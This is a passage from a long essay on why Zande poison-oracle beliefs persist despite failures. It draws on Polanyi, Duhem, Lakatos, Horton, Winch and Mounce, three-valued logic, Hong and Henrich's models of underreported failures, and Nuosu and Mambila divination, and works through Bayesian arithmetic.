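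Several people can also sustain circular reasoning together. Polanyi retells an explorer's story about two men who went looking for honey. One found four trees full of it and the other found only one. When the luckier man went back for his honey, a lion killed him. A soothsayer's oracle blamed the other man, who had supposedly turned himself into a lion out of envy. He denied it, failed a poison ordeal and finally confessed. Polanyi thought the man had come to believe the charge, because he had always trusted the oracle and had no concept of accidental death. But the explorer also mentions torture, so the confession is poor evidence of what he believed. The Azande accused of witchcraft, who said they had known nothing about it and blew water as a sign of goodwill, are a better example. Even so, the gesture was so easy that some may have made it without believing the verdict.

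The system also has further explanations in reserve. Polanyi called these epicycles, after the extra circles that astronomers once added to the planets' paths to make them fit observations. His Zande example is Evans-Pritchard's list of eight causes of a bad answer. The men discussing Bamina's future came up with other explanations as they talked, so no list of them would be complete.

Polanyi called the remaining protection "suppressed nucleation", a chemist's metaphor. A crystal starts to grow only when enough molecules come together, and smaller clusters dissolve. A new idea likewise needs several supporting facts, but people meet these facts one at a time and dismiss each of them. The Azande adjusted the dose and cleaned dead birds before eating them, which both suggest that benge is a natural poison. But a man who had never considered that idea had no reason to connect the two habits.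 Evans-Pritchard asked what would happen if someone gave benge to a bird without speaking to it. The Azande were not interested, and he thought that if the bird died they would say the powder was not good benge.

Suppressed nucleation is probably the most important of the three, because it works even when nobody makes an excuse. Polanyi's claims about language are less convincing. He held that nobody can consistently express a doubt about a theory in the language that contains it, and he quoted Evans-Pritchard's remark that Azande "have no other idiom in which to express their thoughts". But English speakers talk about witches without believing in them, and did not need a new language to do so. Azande who doubted a prince or a medicine could say so in Zande. They lacked a rival explanation, which is a smaller obstacle than lacking the words for one.

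### Anomalies in chemistry

Polanyi thought that scientists protected their beliefs in the same ways. In the late nineteenth century, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed that some substances split into charged particles in water, with a fixed balance between the split and unsplit forms. Measurements fitted his law for weak acids such as acetic acid, but from the start they contradicted it for common salt and sulphuric acid. For more than thirty years, chemists printed these discrepancies in their textbooks as "anomalies" and kept the law. Polanyi remembered being amazed when, in about 1919, he first heard someone suggest that the anomalies refuted it. Chemists generally abandoned the law for these substances only after they had a detailed alternative, based on the electrical forces between the particles.

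Polanyi's other example is closer to the excuse of a broken taboo. From the 1890s, the chemist H. B. Baker reported that extreme drying could stop normally fast reactions. Some of his samples took up to three years to dry. When other chemists failed to get his results, people could reasonably assume that they had not dried their samples enough. Nobody disproved the effect, but by 1952 most active chemists had stopped believing in it because their theories had changed. Polanyi compared their lack of interest to the Azande's response when Evans-Pritchard suggested dosing a bird in silence.

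These examples show that scientists can ignore contrary evidence for decades. But the chemists who ignored the anomalies also measured them and wrote them down, so anyone with a new theory had thirty years of figures to test it against. The Azande threw bad powder away and kept no count of its failures. Chemists also had a good reason to keep Arrhenius's law while they looked for something better, because it worked well for weak acids, while benge had no comparable success.

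Polanyi defended science without relying on such differences. He wrote that scientists and Azande choose which facts to attend to by the same process, but that science "is more often right in its application of it". He thought there were good reasons to prefer science to magic, but that nobody could state them fully without declaring a personal belief in science. He was right that describing how people hold a belief does not settle whether it is true. But a Zande could declare his belief in benge just as sincerely, so such declarations cannot help an undecided person choose between science and the oracle.

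### Why one failure does not refute a theory

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. It tests the hypothesis together with many assumptions about the equipment and the conditions. The poison oracle can serve as an example. Let T be the claim that benge answers truly when nothing interferes with it. To predict what two chickens will do, a man must also assume that the powder comes from the right creeper (A), that nobody who handled it broke a taboo (B), and that no witch is interfering (C). From all four, he can predict that the two tests will agree (O):

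(T and A and B and C) → O

If the tests contradict each other, O is false. Logic then allows him to conclude only that the four claims are not all true:

not (T and A and B and C)

The dead chickens do not show which claim is false. A man who gives up C and blames a witch has made no logical mistake. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

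Astronomers have benefited from the freedom to keep a theory when observations seem to contradict it. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted position. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the laws, so they looked for another planet near the sun, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit. The two planets looked like equally reasonable explanations when astronomers first proposed them.

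Since everyone rescues theories, philosophers have looked for a way to tell a reasonable rescue from an empty one. Karl Popper would accept a new assumption only if it made the theory easier to test. The Neptune hypothesis met this standard because astronomers could use it to work out where to point their telescopes. Imre Lakatos preferred to judge a whole series of changes to a theory. He called a series progressive if it led to new predictions and some of them came true, and degenerating if it only explained known failures.

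One excuse for the oracle's failures is that the poison was stale. In an example with invented figures, fresh powder kills half of all birds and stale powder kills one in ten.

| Powder | Both birds die | Both survive | One dies and one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Stale | 1% | 81% | 18% |

As a claim about the strength of the powder, the excuse easily meets Popper's test of falsifiability. It predicts that old powder will produce far more double survivals than fresh powder and almost no double deaths, which could be checked by giving each powder to enough chickens. But the excuse cannot explain why both birds died. It also cannot fully explain a false verdict that passed both tests, because any such verdict includes a bird that died when it should have lived.

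But the man who blames stale powder wants to keep believing that good powder tells the truth. Unless he checks that fresh powder contradicts itself much less often than chance would, his excuse protects the oracle without adding any evidence for it. If fresh powder contradicts itself too, he can blame a witch, which yields no new prediction about the chickens. In Lakatos's terms, this series of excuses is degenerating, even though blaming stale powder was a sensible first step.

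Lakatos's test sets no point at which someone should abandon a failing theory. Chemists kept Arrhenius's law for decades, and astronomers kept Newton's laws even though they did not fully account for Mercury's orbit. A Zande householder with a dozen chickens and no rival theory had less opportunity than these scientists to discover that his excuses for the oracle's failures were unproductive.

### Horton and the lack of alternatives

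Robin Horton, an anthropologist who worked among the Kalabari of Nigeria, thought the main difference between scientists and people like the Azande was whether they could see an alternative to their theories. Horton (1967), in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science*, called a setting "closed" if people had no developed awareness of alternatives, and "open" if they did. He argued that in a closed setting, established beliefs seem absolute and any threat to them causes great anxiety. He quotes an Ijo man who, after a missionary told him to throw away his old gods, asked whether God really wanted people to climb to the top of a tall palm tree, take their hands off it and fall.

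Horton agreed that scientists make excuses. When a good theory fails a test, they may blame dirty equipment or a misread meter, much as an oracle's operator would. But they know that their theory replaced an earlier one, so they can imagine something replacing it. They therefore keep count of its successes and failures, and turn against it if the failures pile up. In traditional communities, according to Horton, a sick man goes from one diviner to another without anyone keeping such a count.

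Horton also explained why theories of misfortune are so hard to refute. If a theory links four causes to four different illnesses, and a man removes the supposed cause of his illness but stays ill, the theory is probably wrong. If all four causes produce the same illness, a diviner can say that one of the other three was responsible. But then the patient cannot tell from his symptoms which cause to deal with. Horton thought divination existed to solve this problem by giving a definite answer.

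This fits Zande witchcraft well, since any neighbour's mangu could cause the same fever. It fits the excuses for benge less well, because the Azande chose among them largely by how the birds had behaved. They linked different causes to different effects, as Horton thought modern diagnosticians do. Horton also makes modern diagnosis sound too easy, since many diseases cause a fever and doctors often need further tests to tell them apart.

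In *Horton Revisited* (2007), the philosopher Lansana Keita argues that Horton's comparison with science holds for the empirical, proto-scientific and metaphysical parts of African thought, but not for traditional religious expression. Evens, in *Witchcraft and self craft*, rejects the word "closed" and argues that Zande witchcraft is open in a limited but profound sense. Horton recalls in *Tradition and modernity revisited* (1993), an essay first published in 1982, that more scholars attacked his article than agreed with it. By then he had dropped the contrast between open and closed. Instead, he contrasted people who value knowledge because their ancestors passed it down, and who mostly share one set of theories, with people who expect knowledge to improve and make rival theories compete.

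The Zande evidence supports the revision. By the late 1920s, the Azande had seen mission schools, government courts that ignored oracles, and an anthropologist who argued with them about tree stumps. They knew that other people thought differently, yet they still trusted benge. Awkward questions didn't seem to make them especially anxious either. Prince Gangura answered one with a smile, and Mekana answered another with a joke. Horton could have replied that hearing about an alternative is different from having a developed awareness of it, but this makes his original theory hard to test. His later idea about competition is easier to check, and it fits the Azande, who ranked their oracles instead of making them compete.

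### Winch's objection and the replies

The British philosopher Peter Winch objected to treating the oracle as a rival to science. *Para comprender a una sociedad primitiva*, the Spanish translation of his 1964 essay "Understanding a Primitive Society", begins with two examples from Evans-Pritchard's articles of the 1930s. A potter who thinks grit has cracked his pot, and examines the pieces to find out, is thinking logically and scientifically. A man who believes witches cause illness, and consults an oracle when someone falls ill, is thinking logically but not scientifically. Evans-Pritchard explained the difference by saying that scientific ideas agree with objective reality and magical ideas do not.

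Winch agreed that the Azande were being logical, but he disagreed with this account of science. He argued that people learn to tell the real from the unreal by taking part in particular activities. Someone untrained in physics could watch a laboratory experiment without being able to say what its result was. If scientific standards decide what counts as real in science, Evans-Pritchard could not use them to prove that science as a whole fits reality better than magic does. He would need a standard independent of both, and he did not offer one. Winch gave the example of the biblical Job, whom God rebuked for losing sight of God's reality, an error that no experiment could have corrected.

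Winch thought that people's ideas must be checkable against something independent of what they happen to think, and that giving this up would lead to extreme relativism, in which any belief is as good as any other. He was also willing to call some magic irrational. A black mass, for example, makes sense only as a distortion of the Christian mass, so Christians can criticise it using ideas that it depends on. Zande magic was one of the foundations of Zande life, not a distortion of something else.

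*Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014), a commentary on the essay, explains that Winch saw the oracle's answers as guides to action. On this view, a wrong answer from benge is not a failed hypothesis. Winch compared a Zande without an oracle to an engineer who has to build a bridge without mathematics.

Part of Winch's essay answers the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who had recently criticised his approach. MacIntyre argued that we cannot explain why people hold a belief without considering whether they have good reason to, and that we have to judge this by our own standards. In his view, a people with no science might reasonably believe that their rites worked, but anyone who has learned how to test whether something works cannot ignore those tests. Winch replied that to understand another way of life we may have to extend our own standards, not just apply them. Even *A Defence of Winch* (1970),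 which answers another of his critics, allows that MacIntyre's objections may have some force.

The philosopher H. O. Mounce (1973), in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, accepts Winch's argument about reality, but says it proves only that Zande magic could have its own standards of what is real, not that it does. Winch's evidence was that Azande went on consulting the oracle whatever happened afterwards. Mounce points out that they also took great trouble to explain its false answers, and they would have had nothing to explain if they had not meant the answers to be true.

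He makes the same point about the second test. A man who asks whether Ndoruma put bad medicine on his roof wants to know whether Ndoruma did it. He would have asked a witness if he could, and he might have checked whether the witness was reliable. Repeating the question on another bird is a similar check. Mounce contrasts this with a scene in Tolstoy where Caucasian tribesmen, surrounded by Russian cavalry, sing a death lament and tie themselves together. They do not expect the ceremony to save them or to tell them anything, so no later event could prove it wrong.

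Mounce has the stronger argument, and Evans-Pritchard recorded evidence for it that Mounce does not use, such as the Azande's habit of judging different owners' poison partly by later events. The oracle guided their actions, but people also act on weather forecasts and still want them to be right. *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006) adds that philosophers have overlooked how secular such peoples can be. The Azande who repaired granaries and carved bowls already knew how to find out whether something worked, so a critic can judge the oracle by that standard without borrowing one from European science.

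Winch's view fits some consultations. A husband who cited the oracle to keep his wife at home may not have cared much whether the answer was true, and Evans-Pritchard mainly needed a verdict that satisfied his companions. But both men depended on other people believing the oracle's answers were true.

Mounce also thinks Evans-Pritchard was wrong to call the Azande simply mistaken, because a mistaken belief could have been true. He finds their beliefs absurd, but says that Europeans are tempted by equally absurd ones. A couple who lose a wedding ring may feel that their marriage is now in danger. Someone who sticks a pin through the eye in a drawing of his mother, and then hears that she is going blind, may briefly feel responsible. Such thoughts come naturally, but most people soon dismiss them. The Azande treated similar thoughts as serious questions and had a public procedure for answering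 them.

### If one man is a witch, is his whole clan?

Philosophers who ask whether the Azande used a different kind of logic usually discuss the inheritance of mangu. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, gives the puzzle in a version by the philosopher Richard Jennings:

1. All witches, and only witches, have witchcraft substance.
2. The children of a witch always inherit it if they are of the same sex as the witch.
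3. A clan is a group of people related through the male line.
4. A certain man in the clan is a witch.
5. Therefore every man in the clan is a witch.

Evans-Pritchard wrote that Azande "see the sense of this argument but they do not accept its conclusions". In practice, they regarded only a known witch's close paternal relatives as witches.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the four premises. They show that the man's sons and his sons' sons are witches, but not that his brothers or cousins are. To include them, we must also assume that he could only have got the substance from his father, his father from his grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor the whole clan shares. The Azande seem to have assumed something like this for close relatives, because an autopsy that found no mangu in a man cleared his close relatives too. If they had applied the rule to the whole clan, one autopsy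 could have convicted every man in it and another could have cleared them all.

David Cooper proposed in 1975 that the Azande were in effect using a logic with three values: true, false and indeterminate. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had invented this logic, and Hans Reichenbach had applied it to quantum mechanics. Cooper thought the Azande regarded the claim that witchcraft is inherited as untestable, and therefore as neither true nor false. This would explain why the contradiction did not trouble them.

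A calculation, which is not Cooper's, shows how this could work. In Łukasiewicz's logic, "true" has the value 1, "indeterminate" ½ and "false" 0, and "if p then q" has the value 1 − p + q, capped at 1. Suppose "he is a witch" has the value 1 for the proven witch, ½ for one of his sons and 0 for that son's own son. Then "if the father is a witch, so is the son" has the value 1 − 1 + ½ = ½ for the first pair and 1 − ½ + 0 = ½ for the second. The inheritance rule is indeterminate for both pairs, so witchcraft can fade out within a family without contradiction.

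The mathematics works, but there is little evidence that the Azande thought this way. Merrilee Salmon objected in 1978 that Cooper had confused claims that are hard to test directly with claims that nobody could ever test. The Azande could test for mangu by autopsy. She also argued that their indifference to a contradiction did not make it indeterminate. They firmly believed that not everyone was a witch, so they would have said it was false that everyone was a witch.

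Salmon thought ordinary logic was enough. Someone who knows that an argument's conclusion is false can reject one of its premises, and the Azande did. Some said that a man's mangu (witchcraft substance) could stay "cool" and do no harm, so having it did not make him a witch in practice. Others said that only very close relatives inherited it. According to Evans-Pritchard, a proven witch's relatives might also claim that he was illegitimate, so his guilt did not reflect on them. Timm Triplett defended Salmon's reading in 1988.

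Jennings replied in 1989 that these were individuals' answers, not established Zande doctrine. He thought the Azande had no need to resolve the contradiction because it caused them no practical difficulty. Being told that it is both raining and not raining is a problem, he wrote, because "we cannot both take and not take the umbrella". Barry Barnes and David Bloor likewise regarded logic as a set of conventions that people learn, and denied that it places fixed limits on how people can think.

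In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), Bloor compared the Azande with people who define a murderer as someone who deliberately kills another person. A visitor might argue that bomber pilots must therefore be murderers, since they deliberately kill people. Most people would see the visitor's point, reject the conclusion and draw a distinction they had never needed before. Bloor used the comparison to argue that people adjust their logic to fit their institutions. But the comparison supports Salmon at least as well, since drawing a new distinction is an ordinary way to avoid a contradiction.

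The second test is good evidence against the idea that the Azande tolerated contradictions in general, because they did not act when the results from the two chickens conflicted. Yet a contradiction about distant clansmen did not stop them from acting. French explains the difference by distinguishing beliefs about plain facts from ideas that people accept without fully understanding them. Most Europeans believe in electricity but could not say exactly how it works, and would not notice if two of their ideas about it conflicted. Evans-Pritchard found the Azande similarly unsure of how witchcraft worked, and they often told him that an older man or a witch-doctor might know more.

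French's distinction explains why the Azande paid little attention to the puzzle, and Salmon's reading explains what they said when Evans-Pritchard made them consider it. The two are compatible, and neither requires a special Zande logic. The "always" in the second premise may also overstate what the Azande believed. If they only ever meant that close relatives share witchcraft, they could answer Evans-Pritchard without revising anything, by stating a limit they had never needed to mention.

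## Formal models and comparative fieldwork: how a method that does not work keeps its reputation

No Zande kept a count of how often benge was right. A man judged it from his own consultations, other people's stories and seeing respected men rely on it. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (2021), Ze Hong and Joseph Henrich built a computer model of people who learn from these three kinds of evidence. They found that a whole population could overrate a method that seldom works, even though people took account of every failure they heard about.

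### How the model works

In the model, a person's opinion of a method depends on two numbers, α for her evidence that the method works and β for her evidence that it does not. Her best estimate of how often it works is α/(α + β). The two numbers also define a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible she finds each possible success rate. The curve narrows as she gets more evidence.

Suppose she starts with α = 1 and β = 1, so her estimate is 50%. She then learns of one success and nine failures. Now α is 2 and β is 10, and her estimate is 17%. If nobody had told her about six of the failures, β would be only 4 and her estimate would be 33%. (These figures are invented.)

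| Symbol | Meaning in the model |
|---|---|
| α₀, β₀ | Evidence for and against the method that a person starts with (her prior belief) |
| r | How often the method really gives the wanted result |
| θ | Share of failures that nobody reports |
| b, c | Benefit of a success and cost of trying |
| w₀ | Weight that people give to seeing someone else use the method |

Every generation starts with the same prior belief. Its members learn from what some people in the previous generation did and how it turned out, and then from their own attempts. Each person draws a success rate p at random from her curve and uses the method if p × b is greater than c. Hong and Henrich ran the simulation until the spread of opinions settled.

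The modelers assumed that nobody asks whether the method does better than chance. They thought this was realistic because many problems go away by themselves, and a patient who recovers is likely to remember the ritual that came just before.

### What raised the estimates

In the results Hong and Henrich plotted, the method's true success rate was 10%. When people started with little prior evidence in its favour (α₀ = 1), their average estimate of that rate settled at 11%. It settled at 22% when α₀ was 10 and at 34% when α₀ was 20. The prior kept its influence despite experience because each new generation started with it afresh.

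This result is partly built into the model, because the prior never changes. Hong and Henrich say that a prior can come from evolved intuitions or from a learned view of the world. But if parents teach that view, they could teach it with less conviction after a lifetime of failed divinations.

Underreporting of failures also raised the estimates. Hong and Henrich compared populations that hid none, 30% or 60% of their failures, and found that opinions stayed much closer to the truth when people hid none. They suggest several reasons for underreporting: people remember what fits their beliefs, diviners advertise their successes, and someone who talks about failures may seem to be challenging an accepted custom.

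A formula that is simpler than the model shows the size of the effect on what people hear. If a method works a share r of the time and people hide a share θ of its failures, the proportion of successes among the reports is:

r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − θ))

If a method works 10% of the time, successes make up 14% of reported results when people hide 30% of failures, and 22% when they hide 60%. If an oracle is right half the time and people hide 80% of its failures, 83% of reports are favourable.

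People can also overrate a method by watching who uses it. Henrich had argued that learners sensibly attend to costly actions, since few people would pay for something they thought was worthless. But a person may pay for something she merely hopes will work. If a cure is worth ten times the diviner's fee, anyone who thinks it has more than a 10% chance of working should try it. A desperate sceptic and a firm believer will then both go to the diviner, and their neighbours cannot tell which of them believes. Evans-Pritchard's neighbours could have mistaken him for a believer in this way when he followed the oracle.

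This effect was fairly small in the simulations. The average estimate was 9% when the benefit was five times the cost, 15% at ten times and 14% at twenty times. At the lowest of these benefits, only 11% of people were still using the method at the end, and newcomers took the inaction of the rest as evidence against it. Other people's behaviour can therefore also lower a method's reputation.

The three influences had stronger effects when combined. Even people who began as sceptics could come to overrate the method if the benefit was large and they gave great weight to what others did. Hong and Henrich conclude that a method does not have to seem natural to win people over. They cite Margaret Mead's finding that among the Manus of Papua New Guinea, adults were more prone to supernatural beliefs than children.

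The simulations show what could happen, since Hong and Henrich chose the values. Benge differed from their 10% method because its valid verdicts on yes-or-no questions would have been right about half the time by chance. The model also does not represent excuses separately, which Evans-Pritchard described in most detail.

### Ten answers, five of them wrong

A simpler calculation, which is not Hong and Henrich's, can compare excuses with underreporting. Suppose a man thinks the oracle is right either 90% of the time or half the time. He starts out 99% sure of the 90% figure, so his odds are 99 to 1. He then checks ten answers and finds five right and five wrong.

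Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has him multiply his odds after each answer by this ratio:

chance of the result if the oracle is right 90% of the time ÷ chance of the result if it is right half the time

Each right answer multiplies the odds that the oracle works by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After five right answers and five wrong ones, the odds are 99 × 1.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.6 to 1, so a man who was almost certain of the oracle now thinks it is probably no better than a coin toss.

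If he hears about all five successes but only one of the five failures from the same ten answers, the odds are 99 × 1.8⁵ × 0.2, or about 374 to 1, so he becomes more confident than he was before.

Now suppose he hears about everything but expects witches and broken taboos to spoil 40% of consultations, making their answers random. Under the favourable hypothesis, he expects the oracle to be right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the time. A wrong answer is then less surprising, so it lowers his confidence in the oracle by less.

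| What the man hears and expects | Effect of a right answer | Effect of a wrong answer | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten results, no spoiling | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Five right, one wrong, no spoiling | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | 374 to 1 |
| All ten results, 40% spoiled | × 1.48 | × 0.52 | 27 to 1 |

The excuses slow the loss of belief without stopping it. If half the answers keep turning out wrong, the man without excuses reaches even odds after about nine checks, and the man with excuses after about 35. After a hundred, he should put the odds at about 5,000 to 1 against the oracle.

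This works only if he decides beforehand how much spoiling to expect and then counts every result. If he instead dismisses each failure as spoiled after it happens, he is left with five successes and no failures, which gives odds of about 1,900 to 1. The Azande usually explained failures after they happened, so they were much closer to the man who dismisses failures than to the one who expected 40% spoiling.

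Excuses and underreporting also reinforce each other. Without excuses, people would have to hide more than about 63% of failures before the odds that the method works started to rise, but if listeners already expect 40% of consultations to be spoiled, hiding just over 40% of failures is enough.

Underreporting cannot explain everything about benge, though. The men sitting around the operator saw the contradiction themselves when both chickens died. Excuses protected the oracle among these men, while underreporting would have protected it among people who heard about the consultation later. Evans-Pritchard did not measure how often Azande passed on stories of failure, but he noted that families did not pool their experience, and princes punished people for revealing verdicts.

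### Nuosu clients who doubt and compare

Hong and Henrich have also studied divination among the Nuosu, a people of more than two million in the mountains of southwest China. The Nuosu have hospitals but attribute many illnesses to the ghosts of dead relatives. To find out which ghost is responsible, the patient or a relative rubs a raw egg over the patient's body. A diviner then breaks the egg into a bowl of water, reads the bubbles and recommends a ritual, usually with an animal sacrifice.

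Hong and Henrich recorded 23 Nuosu divination sessions between 2021 and 2022, 12 of them commercial (*Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination*). In 17 sessions the diviner named the patient's symptoms, about two per session, and clients agreed with 46% of them on average. In 10 of the commercial sessions the diviner also described the client's family, home or past, with an average success rate of 55%.

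These figures do not show that the diviners knew anything. Many of their statements would fit almost anyone, for example that the patient had headaches or an older relative had died. They could also reinterpret a statement after a client rejected it. When a client said a relative had not lost a child, the diviner might say that a miscarriage or abortion counted, or that the event was still to come. Clients may also have agreed out of politeness, especially at a market stall with people watching.

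Many Nuosu are well aware of this. One 24-year-old man mocked a diviner's typical claim that there were red or white clothes in the house, and asked who didn't own red clothes. Others complained privately about the cost of sacrifices. A chicken or piglet costs roughly US$20 to $60, and a sheep or goat can cost as much as $500. Clients also tell diviners not to soften bad news.

Villagers deal with doubt by comparing diviners. In the 2021 study, 96% of 76 villagers from the Yi (the official group that includes the Nuosu) and the neighbouring Wa said that some diviners were better than others. All 16 people asked about consulting several diviners compared it to consulting several doctors. Nuosu clients often follow whichever diviner best describes the patient's symptoms.

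This can make luck look like skill, even though it sounds sensible. Suppose each diviner names two symptoms and has an independent 46% chance of being right about each. One diviner will get both right about 21% of the time, but if a client visits three, at least one will do so about half the time. (This calculation is not Hong and Henrich's.) The client then trusts the successful diviner's opinion about the ghost, which nobody can check.

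The Nuosu also check diagnoses with a second method. A bimo, a literate male ritual specialist, burns dried grass on a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks to learn whether the proposed sacrifice will satisfy the ghost. If the sign is bad, they propose another animal or repeat the procedure until they get a good sign. The second Zande test could leave the men without a verdict, but the Nuosu check always ends in approval if the client keeps going.

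Another ritual shows how diviners try to prove their honesty. The Nuosu attribute some illnesses to a dead relative's cremated remains, which they believe have returned to hide under the patient's floor. The diviner marks the spot from a distance, by throwing a knife or bowl or pointing a long stick, so that nobody can accuse him of planting anything. The family digs there, sometimes drilling through concrete with an electric drill, and sorts through the debris without him. They often find bits of charcoal, which is unsurprising because people used to cook over wood fires on these floors. The Nuosu are more impressed when someone finds a tooth or bone.

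Even when a patient stays ill, people may not blame the diagnosis. The diviner names the ghost, but somebody then has to drive it away, and either step could have failed. According to Hong and Henrich, people often blame the exorcism, or say that the spirits were unwilling or that the patient was fated to be ill. The Nuosu, like the Azande, therefore doubt particular specialists much more readily than the method, but most do not expect it to work every time. When the researchers asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic worked, the average answer was 64% of the time, and 9% of them said never.

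### The failures people kept to themselves

In *Ghost, Divination, and Magic among the Nuosu*, Hong collected more direct evidence of underreporting. He asked 72 people to imagine that a sick friend had held a healing ritual, then asked how willing they would be to tell others about the result. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average willingness was 4.01 if the friend had recovered and 3.25 if not. About 15% were unwilling to mention the failure.

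They gave good reasons for keeping quiet. Nobody likes to dwell on a friend's illness, and the specialist was often a friend or relative whose reputation might suffer. Some feared that an offended specialist would curse them. Many thought people should simply not hire him again and didn't need to tell anyone why. This protects one household from a bad specialist, but other households still have to find out for themselves.

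The difference also appeared outside ritual. Hong asked students at three nearby colleges similar questions about hospital treatment, and their answers averaged 3.70 after a recovery and 3.34 after a failure. This gap was about half as large as the gap for ritual, though the students were also mostly from a different ethnic group. Both surveys asked people what they would do, and their answers may not match how they really talk.

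Predictions of a baby's sex came closer to real behaviour. Many Nuosu believe that dreaming of a knife or gun means a boy and dreaming of earrings or a bracelet means a girl. Hong asked people about predictions they had made or heard of, and specifically asked them to recall failures. Of the 39 people who remembered any predictions, only two mentioned a failure. By their accounts, 94% of the predictions were correct, although guessing would be right about half the time.

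If dreams predict nothing, people would have had to report only about one failure in sixteen to produce that figure. Hong doubts that unreported failures alone could explain it. After a boy is born, a mother may misremember her dream or decide that something in it must have meant a boy. One woman had seven dreams that pointed to girls, gave birth to a boy each time, and concluded that her dreams worked in reverse.

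A listener who knew about underreporting could correct for it. In the example of the ten answers, someone who knew that four out of five failures went unreported would end up with odds of about 29 to 1 instead of 374 to 1. Hong found no sign that people did this. In group discussions, many were confident that dreams matched the sex of the baby.

Chinese historical records seem to have the same bias. Hong and his co-workers found substantial underreporting of failures in accounts of rainmaking and dream divination. Rainmaking is especially easy to overrate because every drought ends. If there is a one-in-ten chance of rain each day, a ritual that lasts ten days will seem to succeed about 65% of the time. If writers also leave out some of the failures, a later official who consults the records will find an impressive list of successes. But the records are poor evidence of what farmers remembered,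 since people who had watched their crops die would have known that the ritual had failed.

Rainmaking continues despite modern technology. During a severe drought in 2021, the Taiwanese government organised a public ritual at which officials and local people prayed to the sea goddess Mazu for rain.

### How well would a guesser do?

Complete records would not help someone who did not know how often guessing would succeed. Hong asked Nuosu participants to judge a diviner who had correctly predicted the sex of 50 babies out of 100. More than half of the 159 participants rated his ability as mediocre, which Hong says is a mildly positive word in this context, and more than a quarter rated it high or very high.

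He also asked how many babies out of 100 someone with no special ability would get right by guessing. The average answer from 114 people was 26. Fewer than 15% said 50, and nearly as many said five or fewer.

The question was so hard to explain that the researchers sometimes had to act out a man with his eyes shut, pointing at imaginary pregnant women and muttering "boy" or "girl". Some participants may have imagined a fool who was bound to guess badly. But Hong writes that college-educated people made similar mistakes in other surveys, so lack of schooling probably doesn't fully explain them.

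The mistake would favour any method that gives one of two answers. Suppose the man who checks ten answers thinks a useless oracle would be right only 26% of the time. Five right and five wrong would then leave his odds at about 2.2 to 1 in the oracle's favour, instead of the 0.6 to 1 he would get by assuming 50%, as for a coin toss. He would think the oracle probably works even though he had counted correctly.

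We do not know whether the Azande would have made this mistake. The second test gave them a better measure, because a contradiction is plainly a failure whatever someone thinks about guessing. But they would still have needed to know how many contradictions to expect by chance.

### Crabs, spiders and better questions

The Mambila of Cameroon are more tolerant of contradictions than the Azande were. Their diviners question a spider or land crab that lives in a hole. A diviner places an old pot with its base knocked out over the hole and puts a stick on one side and a stone on the other to stand for the two possible answers. He lays marked leaf cards over the hole, taps on the pot as he asks his question, and leaves for ten to fifteen minutes. When the animal comes out, it moves the cards, and he reads the answer from where they end up.

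*Spiders In and Out of Court* describes how he then repeats the question with the stick and stone swapped. If the animal pushes the cards the same way again, the two answers conflict. Like the Zande second test, the swap removes any bias towards one answer.

The Mambila also ask questions whose answers they know or will soon find out, such as "Am I here?" or "Will I eat maize porridge today?" If a pot keeps giving wrong answers or disagreeing with other pots, the diviner abandons it. Unlike most Azande trials of new powder, these tests check whether the answers are true.

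This testing still does not identify a pot that can detect witches. A pot that gives random answers will pass three such tests in a row one time in eight. A diviner who tries eight such pots can therefore expect to keep one, and it will be right only half the time on later questions. (This arithmetic is not Zeitlyn's.) The diviner may also ask whether witches are interfering with the animal. As with benge, the answer could not be trusted if the oracle were bewitched, but Zeitlyn could not get the diviners to see this problem.

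Zeitlyn is mainly interested in what happens when serious questions get contradictory answers. In *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers*, he argues that diviners treat a contradiction as a reason to explore new possibilities. They may decide that the animal is "criticizing the question". He compares this to ordinary conversation, where someone invited to the pub might reply, "Have you looked in your diary?" to hint that the question has missed something. He borrowed the idea from an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which students made sense of random answers from a supposed counsellor.

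A diviner who gets conflicting answers about one suspected cause of an illness can ask about a wider range of causes. Zeitlyn (2021), in *Divination and Ontologies*, adds that reformulating questions helps keep the future open. The men discussing Bamina did something similar when, after a contradiction about his new home, they asked who was threatening him.

The drawback is that the contradiction no longer counts against the oracle. As with benge, answers that are right 90% of the time would contradict each other in 18% of double tests, and random answers would do so in half. A contradiction should therefore multiply the odds in the oracle's favour by 0.18/0.5 = 0.36. A diviner who takes it as a comment on his question can leave the odds unchanged however many contradictions he sees.

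An unexpected answer is sometimes a good reason to reconsider a question. A doctor whose test results conflict, for example, may rightly suspect that the patient has two diseases. The doctor can then find out whether the new diagnosis leads to a better treatment, but a diviner who asks about another witch can check the answer only by consulting the same crab.

Zeitlyn wrote in 1990 that he had never heard a Mambila express outright doubt about divination during his fieldwork. His later work gives a more varied picture. *Mambila Divination* draws on more than 600 cases and pays more attention to clients. In an interview with Feuchtwang (2020), *David Zeitlyn on his book, Mambila Divination*, he said that even diviners had often been reluctant to divine at moments of crisis in their own lives, and that more people than he expected had tried divination, disliked the answers and given it up.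 He also said that anthropologists had spent too long talking to diviners and too little talking to their clients. A researcher who meets people only at consultations will miss those who have stopped coming.

### Does it matter that nobody seems to be in charge?

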